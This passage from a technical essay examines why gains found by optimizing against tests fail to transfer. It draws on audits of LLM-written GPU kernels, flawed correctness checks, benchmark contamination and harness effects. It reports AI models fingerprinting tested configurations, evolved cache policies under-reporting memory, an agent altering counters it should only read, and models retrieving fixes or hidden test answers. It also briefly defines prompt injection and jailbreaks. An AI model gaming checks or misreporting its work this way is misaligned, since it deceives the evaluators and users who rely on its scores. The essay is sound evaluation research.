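More direct evidence supports training on varied cases. In the spot-instance study, varied traces reduced the losses on unseen workloads. The evolved prefetchers, trained on traces from four suites, kept their lead on software from a fifth source. Zhu and colleagues suggest improving results on sets like Taillard's by adding instances of other sizes and distributions to the training data, as recent work does. But varied training cases can help only with differences the developer thought to include, and they did not prevent EVO-MJ from losing most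 of its gain on the held-out traces.

A broad heuristic may also have to give up some performance on familiar cases, because one rule cannot always suit two kinds of workload. A set of complementary heuristics avoids this compromise. Among the instances that Sim and colleagues constructed, nine of their ten heuristics could each win some that the others lost, which suggests that such a set could be useful. The instances show only that such cases exist, not how often users meet them.

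A program that uses a set of heuristics also needs a way to choose among them. For a problem like flow-shop scheduling, it can run every heuristic on the same list of jobs and keep the best schedule, which takes more computing time but never does worse than the best heuristic in the set. In online bin packing, the program cannot move an item after placing it, so it has to choose a heuristic before it knows which one suits the items to come. That choice is another prediction about the workload, and it has to be tested separately on cases from outside the suite.

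## Audits of programs selected by their test score

Reading a program's code sometimes reveals why a gain disappears on new cases, which the score alone does not show. It did so for two of the evolved bin-packing heuristics. Gallego examined programs for graphics processors in the same way and found that many failures came from code that language models had written specifically for the tested settings.

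### Kernels and the loop that selects them

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics processor runs on thousands of threads at once, each usually computing a small part of the result. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives a textbook example of a kernel that multiplies two matrices. Each thread uses its own number to determine which cell of the result to fill. The program launches threads in blocks of 1,024, and it calculates how many blocks to launch by dividing the number of cells by 1,024 and rounding down. Tests that use only 64 × 64 matrices would miss the error this causes, because four blocks cover all 4,096 cells. For a 40 × 40 result, the program launches one block, which fills 1,024 cells and leaves the other 576 untouched.

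Gallego built two suites of kernel tasks for Apple's processors. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) has ten tasks from scientific computing, including simulations of heat, molecules and magnets. The later suite, Metal-ZK, has twelve from cryptography. Each task starts with a working kernel and a written description. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 rewrites the kernel, and the evaluator runs the new version on three visible configurations. The new version is kept only if it beats the best one so far. The model then receives the speed and correctness results for each configuration and tries again, usually for 10 to 15 rounds.

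A configuration is a set of values such as the size of a grid or the prime number used in the arithmetic. The kernel receives these values when it starts, and the task text requires it to handle them in general. The score is

score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3)

where each f is the kernel's speed on one configuration, as a fraction of the highest speed the hardware could sustain. Fractions of 10%, 20% and 40% give a score of 20%. A wrong result on any of the three makes the score zero.

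After the last round, the evaluator runs the final kernel on a fourth, hidden configuration that the search did not use. Gallego counts a search as a win if the final kernel is at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the visible configurations. The win transfers if the final kernel is also correct and at least 5% faster on the hidden one. The prompts did not encourage the models to exploit the test.

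### Sixteen gains that did not transfer

The 65 searches produced 53 wins, of which 37 transferred. Of the 16 other winners, ten ran slower than the starting kernel on the hidden configuration, two gave wrong results, and four were no more than about 2% faster. Gallego traces the failures to four causes:

| Cause | Wins | Example | Speedup on visible configurations | Speedup on hidden configuration |
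|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration fingerprinting | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results on untested settings | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5× | wrong |
| Fitting the statistics of the tested data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement in the hardware | 2 | Wave equation, Opus | 1.26× | 1.00× |

In configuration fingerprinting, a program's behaviour depends on recognising the tested settings, and the untested ones stay slow or wrong. The sumcheck kernel is the clearest case. Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that combines several tables of numbers. With two tables, the kernel takes a pair of values from each, a₀ and a₁ from one and b₀ and b₁ from the other. It extends each pair along a straight line to get a third value, then multiplies matching values:

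a₀b₀,  a₁b₁,  (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀)

If the pairs are 3, 5 and 2, 7, the products are 6, 35 and 7 × 12 = 84. The kernel repeats this throughout the tables and adds the results.

All three visible configurations used two tables. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that computes the three products directly when there are two tables, which Opus's notes called "the benchmark case". For any other number, the kernel runs a general loop, and improving that loop could not raise the score on the visible configurations. On the hidden configuration, which has three tables and a different prime, the kernel was correct but about 10% slower than the one it replaced.

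The task text forbade writing configuration values into the kernel as fixed constants. Opus's kernel complied, because it read the number of tables at run time before choosing a branch. Such a rule evidently does not stop code from handling one value better than the others.

Many users would still be better off with this kernel. Based on the two speedups, their total running time would fall unless three-table jobs previously took up more than about 89% of it. The audit counts this kernel and GPT-5.5's Fourier transform in Metal-Sci as one failure each, but the Fourier transform is far riskier. It has fast code for particular sizes and a fallback whose work grows with the square of the length, so its speedup dropped from 2.95× on the visible sizes to 0.23× on the hidden one. Total running time would rise if jobs of the hidden size previously took up more than about 16% of it.

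Fingerprinting can occur without a branch. In a task that multiplies long binary numbers without carrying, Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each thread keeps a small table. The compiler inlines the routine three times per thread in the visible mode and 15 times in the hidden mode. With 15 copies, the tables no longer fit in the processor's registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34× the original speed. Opus never mentioned the hidden mode in its notes over ten rounds. A second grader in the audit classed the kernel as fitting the tested data's statistics, which is arguably a better description.

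The wrong results came from code that no visible configuration ran. The hidden configuration of the lookup task uses a smaller prime, and Gemini wrote separate arithmetic for it. One constant in that code, which should have been about nine billion, was off by 5. GPT-5.5 wrote the same kind of branch with the correct constant, and its speedup was 46.0× on the visible configurations and 27.2× on the hidden one. In Metal-Sci, Opus wrote separate versions of a statistical sampler for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for every other case. The hidden test had 24 dimensions, so the sampler returned wrong results.

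In the bucket-sum task, only the data differ between the visible and hidden tests, not the settings. The kernel adds points into numbered buckets. The points were spread evenly across the buckets in the visible data, but about 38% of them fell into a single bucket in the hidden data. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to one thread, so most threads had to wait for the thread handling that bucket.

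Separate scores for each visible size can sometimes be used to predict a slowdown at a hidden size, as they could have been for Opus's magnet simulation. It scored 1.13× overall, although it was 4% slower than the original at both of the larger visible sizes. The overall score is the geometric mean across three sizes, so the speedup at the smallest must have been about 1.57×. At the hidden size, which lay between the two larger ones, the simulation was 6% slower.

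In the two harmless cases, the starting kernel was already close to a hardware limit on the hidden configuration. For the wave equation, both the starting and new kernels ran at 97% of the highest speed the memory allowed.

### The gains that transferred

The 37 transfers include four kernels with special code for a hidden setting that was accidentally disclosed in the task text. Excluding these four, 33 of the 53 wins transferred, or 62%. In 15 of the 33, the speedup on the hidden configuration was at least as large as on the visible ones.

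The kernels that transferred best often used one piece of code for every setting. Opus's kernel for adding points on an elliptic curve was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the visible curve and 2.71 times as fast on a hidden one. The kernel reads the curve's prime when it starts and passes it to every calculation. In the binary multiplication task, Gemini's routine needed fewer registers than Opus's, so 15 copies of it still ran well. Its speedup rose from 3.44× to 4.13× in the hidden mode that slowed Opus's kernel to 0.34×.

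Code specialised for particular settings can also transfer to others. Gemini specialised the statistical sampler much as Opus did, but Gallego found that Gemini's version stayed correct at 24 dimensions, where it ran 17.6 times as fast as the original, compared with 10.7 times on the visible settings. For one hash function, Opus wrote and tuned separate code for each of the three widths in the task text. That kernel gained 63% on the visible configurations and 6% on the hidden one.

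The 5% threshold also counts some kernels as transferring even though they lost most of their gain. Opus's lookup kernel dropped from 44.0× to 4.80×, and its bucket-sum kernel from 8.36× to 1.18×. The transfer rate measures only how often some of the gain survived, so users also need to know how much of it remained.

### Removing disclosed settings from the task text

Three of the twelve Metal-ZK task texts revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. To measure the effect, Gallego ran new searches on those tasks with each model, once with the original text and once with the hidden configuration removed, and kept everything else the same.

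With the original text, four of the nine winners contained code written for the hidden setting. All four lost this code when the text no longer mentioned the setting, but the number of winners that passed the hidden test hardly changed, from seven to eight. Two of the three tasks compute hashes, and the same general code works well for both the visible and hidden settings, so mentioning the hidden setting in the text helped little.

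The third task, from the encryption standard Kyber, does arithmetic with the prime 3,329. The hidden configuration uses 8,380,417, the prime of a related standard. The table shows speedups on the hidden configuration, including those from the original audit:

| Model | Original audit, prime disclosed | New search, prime disclosed | New search, prime removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21× | wrong | 2.29× |
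| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96× | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08× | 2.31× | 0.68× |

Gallego concludes that GPT-5.5 passed because of the disclosure. This is plausible, since its kernel had separate code for the disclosed prime. However, the other two models did better without the disclosure. Both had also passed the original audit with the same text they later failed with, so chance alone can produce changes this large. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for settings they have read about, but weak evidence about how much this raises the hidden score.

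A model can still guess a setting that has been removed from the text. In the hash-chain search with the hidden setting removed, GPT-5.5 wrote code for a range of output lengths and tuned it for each one. The range included the hidden length of 32 bytes, which is common in public standards, and at that length the kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the original.

### How firm the failure rate is

The failure rate was 30% (16 of 53 wins). If the wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. They are not fully independent, because the three models worked on the same tasks, and all the tests ran on one type of processor.

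The audit also included only one search for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three of Opus's searches. The hash-chain kernel transferred again. The second binary multiplication search found no improvement, so the audit would have counted one fewer failure with that result. The sumcheck kernel again did well on the visible configurations (5.3×) and badly on the hidden one (0.89×), but for a different reason: it had no branch for two tables and instead had faster arithmetic for the visible prime only.

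The hidden configuration had changed both the prime and the number of tables, so Gallego could not tell from that result which had caused this second sumcheck kernel's gap. Gallego then varied them separately and found that the gap depended on the prime. The first kernel's branch is a likely cause of its slowdown, but the kernel's arithmetic for the hidden prime may also have contributed.

The causes are partly a matter of judgement. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned them and had to support each with specific code or measurements. A second language-model grader, working without the first grader's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Two of the disagreements were over Metal-Sci kernels that were 3% and 6% slower on the hidden size, which the second grader attributed to noise. That may be right, because Gallego found that speeds at a single hidden size could shift by tens of percentage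 points between sessions as the processor's temperature and cache contents changed. He therefore measured the old and new kernels in the same session. Even then, two heat-flow kernels that matched the original on the visible sizes measured 0.82× and 0.86× on the hidden one.

### Kernel tasks with eight hidden shapes

A test with more hidden configurations per task shows more clearly whether code is correct. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which can compile, run and revise code on their own, on 196 kernel tasks. Each task had eight hidden input shapes, including single rows, very long and narrow matrices, and prime-number sizes. The agents worked with HIP, AMD's language for graphics processors, and Triton, whose compiler handles more of the low-level details. In some tasks they started from ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine learning library.

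| Task | Number of tasks | Still correct on hidden shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up an existing HIP kernel | 24 | 93.6–100% |
| Speed up an existing Triton kernel | 148 | 90.9–99.4% |
| Write a new HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 59.7–90.3% |

The ranges cover eight combinations of agent and model, and the percentages exclude cases that the original code could not handle either.

The two HIP groups cover the same 24 operations, so the choice of operation does not explain the difference. An agent that edits a kernel inherits code that already works for many shapes, while one that starts from scratch has to choose its own limits. One new kernel had run 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch, but the agent had fixed its maximum number of rows at 32. When the kernel received 64 rows, it stopped with an error, which is at least easier to notice than a wrong answer.

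Part of the gap probably comes from how it is measured. PyTorch handles almost any valid shape, so a new kernel has to handle the same range. An existing HIP kernel may itself fail on some hidden shapes, and the calculation then excludes those shapes.

Kernels that stayed correct mostly kept their speedup on the hidden shapes. The average speedup of the Triton kernels changed by less than 10%, and for some agents the speedup of the HIP kernels was over 20% higher than on the visible shapes. In Gallego's audit, however, most of the kernels that failed were correct but slow. His hidden configurations often change the type of arithmetic or the number of inputs, which can make a kernel run different code, while those of Younesian and colleagues mainly change the shape. Younesian and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, to design the hidden shapes, so their test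 could miss cases that this model tends to overlook.

### What fixed-shape correctness tests accept

A hidden configuration can reveal wrong results only if the correctness test notices them. KernelBench, a widely used suite of 250 kernel tasks, tries each kernel on random inputs of one fixed shape. For ordinary single-precision numbers, it accepts an output x if it is close enough to the reference value y:

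|x − y| ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |y|

This test can accept incorrect kernels when the correct outputs are tiny. Softmax takes the exponential of each number in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, giving positive shares that add up to 1. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Their exponentials lie between 1 and about 2.72, so the sum is at least 393,216 and no share can exceed about 0.000007. Martínez and Sorensen point out that a kernel that writes only zeros therefore passes. They also found that KernelBench accepts a softmax kernel that skips half of the outputs and one that writes every value one place too far to the right.

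*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels, written by language models, that passed their tests without doing the required work. An automatic check for cheating missed both because it looks for calls to ready-made library functions, and these kernels made none.

The same tolerance is evidently too loose for softmax and too strict for very long sums, where it can reject correct kernels. In one KernelBench task, Martínez and Sorensen found that a textbook matrix multiplication differed from the reference by up to 53.5. The two add the same products in different orders, and computers round after each addition. In single precision, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so adding 1 a thousand times changes nothing, but adding the thousand ones together first gives the right total. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to a method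 of addition that compensates for rounding, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

Tests that use a fixed input shape can miss errors in GPU kernels. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted errors in nine kernels. A fixed-shape test passed all nine, but a test with varied shapes, tighter tolerances and a more precise reference rejected all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels.

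One of the faulty kernels computes softmax in blocks and fills the unused places in the last block with 0 instead of minus infinity. The exponential of 0 is 1, so each unused place adds 1 to the denominator. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the kernel returns 1/4 for each instead of 1/3. A row of 256 leaves no unused places, so the result is correct. In Sarkar's tests, this kernel failed six of ten cases with awkward sizes and none of ten with regular sizes. Varying the shape exposes this fault only if the test includes sizes that do not fill a block.

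Some of the other planted errors are weaker evidence. One kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 and so doubles every output, which KernelBench's tolerance would catch unless the outputs were tiny. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the experiment doesn't measure how often language models make such errors.

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied twelve stricter tests to 2,638 generated kernels that a public system's own evaluator had accepted. The stricter tests rejected 1,487 kernels (56% of the total) that the usual kind of test accepted, while only 14 kernels had the opposite result. A kernel fails the stricter tests if it violates any one of twelve properties, so the 56% may include kernels that would give correct answers in ordinary use.

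Metal-ZK avoids the tolerance problem because its tasks use whole numbers and have exact answers, so its evaluator can reject a kernel for a single wrong digit.

### A cache that under-reported its memory

Some faults raise the score on every workload, so testing on a hidden workload does not reveal them. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to evolve cache eviction policies in a simulator. Each policy keeps notes about every object in the cache and reports the notes' size in bytes to the simulator, which counts it against the cache's capacity.

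Several of the evolved policies, including the one with the best score, reported using 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than the cache had room for, which raised the share of requests the cache could answer. With 200-byte objects, the cache can hold about 11% more objects than it should, but with 4,096-byte objects, only about 0.6% more.

Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the fault by hand. The best policy then improved on a first-in, first-out rule by 1.2% to 13.66%, about as much as several hand-designed policies did. The search had therefore found a real improvement, but the original scores overstated it.

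In ten separate attempts, a coding agent was free to edit the simulator's code. Four of the resulting policies changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. Another released the same piece of memory twice, an error that can crash a program, but no test case triggered it. An evaluator can prevent false reports by taking its own memory measurements and keeping its counters where the policy can't access them. Testing on a hidden workload in the same simulator would have repeated the false measurement.

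### Choosing a hidden test

Developers have to decide which property to hide. Gallego advises against anything that a model can read in the task text or pick from a short public list, such as the primes in encryption standards. A grid size is harder to guess if it doesn't follow the usual pattern. GPT-5.5's magnet and fluid simulations had special code for sizes that are powers of two, and the hidden sizes of 1,536 and 192 exposed it. The distribution of the data and a mode that runs the same code under heavier load are also good properties to hide, since the uneven buckets and the 15 inlined copies revealed problems that no branch in the code showed.

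Users do not always need the settings that are hard to guess. If a company uses only the two standard primes, a kernel with well-tuned code for both is a good choice, even if it would be slow on a third. An unusual hidden setting tests whether the program is general. To predict the program's performance for that company, developers should also test the settings the company uses.

The hidden test should measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels that failed because of fingerprinting gave correct results on the hidden configuration but ran slower than the kernel they replaced, so all eight would have passed a test of correctness alone. The old kernel should be timed on the same configuration in the same session, because a low speed may only reflect a hardware limit or a warm processor.

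Testing one hidden configuration can expose a fault but provides little evidence about untested settings. Under the formula for a single finished component, the margin of error for one test case is wider than the whole scale. If a kernel fails on 30% of the settings that users might choose, one setting chosen at random has a 30% chance of exposing the fault, and eight chosen independently have a 94% chance. Changing one property at a time in some of the tests would also help identify the cause, as it did for the second sumcheck kernel.

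Searching the code for branches on configuration values is an easy first step. It would have found the sumcheck branch before any hidden test was run, but not the register problem in the binary multiplication kernel or a constant that is off by 5. Because the search would also flag useful code, such as the hash kernel with tuned code for all three widths, a branch is a reason to test the other settings but does not prove there is a fault.

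Developers also need to know the cause of each failure to decide how to respond. They can fix a neglected branch by adding its setting to the search, and a strategy that assumes even data by adding uneven data. When the hardware is already at its limit, there is nothing to fix. The causes also affect how to interpret the 30%. Leaving out the two harmless cases and adding the four kernels with code for a disclosed setting would give 18 of 53, or 34%. That probably overstates the failure rate, because general code for the two hash tasks passed the hidden test even when the text did not disclose the setting.

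## Test scores of AI models and agents

The language models that wrote the GPU kernels in Gallego's audit also have benchmark scores. Customers use these scores to compare models, and developers use them to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Researchers can sometimes check a score against a second measurement. The earliest large checks, on image recognition and public contests, were fairly reassuring.

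### Rebuilt test sets and public contests

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image-recognition models on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If they had fitted their models to the particular test images, the models should do worse on new ones. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from those years on the old and new images.

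Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and stayed 31st.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts: fitting to the old test images, a difference in kind between the old and new images, and chance. The new test sets were large enough to limit chance to about one point. To separate the other two parts, they compared models of different ages. Researchers had more opportunity to fit later models to the old images, so the later models' lead should shrink on new ones. Instead it grew. On CIFAR-10, the results lay close to the line

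new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images.

The later models look less favourable when compared by error rate. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The stable ranking is firmer evidence because it is the same whether models are ranked by accuracy or error rate.

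Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, provides a broader check. During a contest, participants see their scores on a public part of the test set. Their scores on a private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these contests as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little sign of it. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the gap was typically under one percentage point, even among the top submissions. Three of these had larger gaps, and all three had unusual test sets. One was not split at random, one used data from only seven people, and one had just 90 public test cases.

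The size of the test sets probably explains much of this result. The accuracy contest with the most entries had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. The union bound gives a margin of error of only about half a percentage point for that many candidates if they are fixed in advance. With 90 cases, the margin is 14 points even for a single finished component. The Kaggle results therefore give a developer little reason to trust an evaluator that runs three configurations that a program can recognise.

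How much tuning on a test set inflates scores also depends on what the search can adjust. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared settings, such as the learning rate, chosen by test score with those chosen on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. That happened in only 13% of searches on a paraphrase-recognition test. The average inflation was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed as long as all of them were tuned in the same way. A learning rate affects the whole model at once, so tuning it offers little opportunity to fit individual test cases, and each search tried only 30 combinations of settings.

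### Underspecification

The models that Recht and colleagues ranked often differed by several points, and the new images closely resembled the old. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied models with almost identical scores, using images that differed more from the originals. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They tested all 50 on artificially damaged ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

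| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would typically be about 11 points apart. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on damaged ones. Scores for a larger model, trained on far more images, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

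D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases. These models may behave very differently on other cases. For example, the cost formulas 10a − 9b and (a + b)/2 from the noise experiments give the same result whenever a and b are equal, so no test on such data can distinguish them.

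Other failures under distribution shift occur because the model does well on the training data by relying on a clue that is missing in use. Retraining on the same data would produce a model with the same weakness. With underspecification, one trained copy may work well in use while another fails, and a developer who trains only one copy cannot tell from its held-out score whether it will work.

The problem also appeared in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and found that accuracy varied more between copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera test had 287 images and the standard test had 3,712, but the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

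A developer can look for underspecification by training several copies and running them all on a stress test. A stress test is a set of cases that differ from the training data in a way that matters in use. Extra copies of a component as small as AMD's 20 KB network would take up little storage, but each still has to be trained and measured.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 with software engineers, three of whom checked each task. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

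OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
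- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, about 3 points above the actual score of 80.9%.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only, which its description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public and were evidently in the model's training data.

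OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identifier.

Strict tests lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so two models that program equally well can score differently because one saw more of the answers. Remembered answers help most on the faulty tasks, which skill alone isn't enough to pass. The audit does not show how many points they added to any model's score. Measuring that would require comparable tasks that the models had not seen.

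OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found much less evidence that models had memorised its answers. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks separately classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

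A model that scored 80.3% failed 19.7% of the tasks. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark, so the faults did not simply cap scores. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, which is too little to explain all of these passes. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the answer or looked it up.

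### Exploiting the scorer

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models taking the test had copied fixes from the software projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reportedly measured how much looking up existing fixes raised a model's score. According to a second-hand account by Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. These solutions accounted for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor blocked access to the change records and restricted the internet, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. If the figures are right, the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, so cheating raised its score by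 much less than the 63% suggests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a harder case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

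| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR usually counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. For GPT-5.6, this gives a result of 11.3 hours, close to Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a model at this level, and could bias the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

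METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI provided some of those results and had to approve the published account, though METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review.

### One model in two harnesses

The harness, the software that presents a test to a model and carries out the model's actions, can greatly change the score even when the tests are sound and nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

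ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. The table shows Astra's scores at four settings for how much it reasons:

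| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described the likely cause. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

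Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. A company should give more weight to the score from the harness that more closely resembles the software it will use. Comparisons between models should use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

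Even the higher score measures performance on only a limited kind of task. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

### Benchmarks to optimise and benchmarks to hold out

A model can also improve in a real but narrow way, so that its score rises on one benchmark but not on others meant to measure the same thing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied this for the AI company Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of smaller models. Each search targeted one of ten faults, such as deception or prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents ran a selection loop over training methods, in which they proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received its scores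 and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues gave their tests separate roles:

- The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement a method achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The overall score was the geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero.
- A held-out benchmark measured the same fault, but the agents never saw it or learned of it.
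- Three capability benchmarks tested general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. They served only to reject methods that clearly damaged the model.
- An audit with a tool called Petri provided the final test. In it, another model invents new situations and tries to provoke the fault in conversation.

For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed the Petri audit as a fresh test of the chosen methods. In that audit, the chosen methods again improved on the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

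Beating an untrained model on a new benchmark is a fairly low standard, and some of the held-out tests were less demanding than others. The power-seeking and privacy tests were new parts of a benchmark the agents had also optimised. The prompt-injection test was more different because the model had to use software tools.

Optimising several benchmarks seems to have been essential for improving scores on other tests. When the agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training. Three more searches each optimised one benchmark for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Each search raised the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other tests was close to zero. On two of these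 benchmarks, a model could score well by refusing nearly everything, which Chen and colleagues caught with a separate check on harmless requests.

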